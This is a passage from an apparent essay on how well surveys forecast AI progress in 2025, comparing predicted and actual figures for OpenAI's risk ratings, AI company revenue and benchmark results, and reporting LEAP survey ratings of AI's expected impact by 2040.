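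The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for helping to make biological and similar weapons. All three ratings went up, so the average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% each time. These questions partly tested whether respondents could predict OpenAI's decisions.

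However, the respondents were unusual in that half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their accuracy on benchmarks is compatible with Todd's claim, which is about experts, superforecasters and the public, who expected less. It also suggests that the evidence available at the start of 2025 was good enough for an accurate forecast. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later, so a belief in early AGI does not explain the survey's accuracy.

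Todd's best reply to the complaint about benchmarks is revenue, because companies can train a model to do well on a test more easily than they can get customers to pay for it. The survey's forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Even people who expected AI to transform the world soon underestimated it. The organisers had given the forecasters an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that the right one was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold from the corrected figure, and tripling would have given only $19.2 billion.

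Results on real tasks also support him, but less consistently. Open mathematical problems have no known solutions for a model to memorise, so solving them is better evidence than a benchmark score. The work-hours figure was also higher than forecast, but its faulty baseline makes it a poor example. Most other work has no comparable record of forecasts and results. The evidence is strong that most experts, superforecasters and members of the public underestimated progress in mathematics and programming, and that nearly everyone underestimated revenue. The evidence about AI's effects on the rest of life is much weaker.

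In 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. The gap between experts and superforecasters roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17.
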